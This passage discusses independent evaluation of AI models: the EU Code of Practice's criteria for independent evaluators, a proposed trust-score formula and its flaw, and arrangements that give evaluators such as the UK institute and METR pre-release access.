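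Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models should use qualified independent external evaluators. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A developer can go without such an evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and can't find anyone suitable.

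Some researchers want to include independence in a numerical score. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, propose a trust score for benchmark datasets about companies' environmental and social records. In simplified form,

trust = σ(*aC* + *bR* + *cI* − *dS*)

where *C* is credibility, *R* reliability, *I* the closeness of human and AI collaboration and *S* self-serving purpose. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Transparency and role separation both enter through *S*, which lowers the score, so the formula makes sense only if they are scored as shortfalls. Because the parts add up, a builder with excellent data could also earn a high score with no separation at all. A minimum requirement for role separation would prevent that.

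None of these standards guarantees access. The UK institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 before its release, but eWeek reported in 2026 that the company had kept its latest model out of the institute's pre-release testing. For a separate set of incidents that year, Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.
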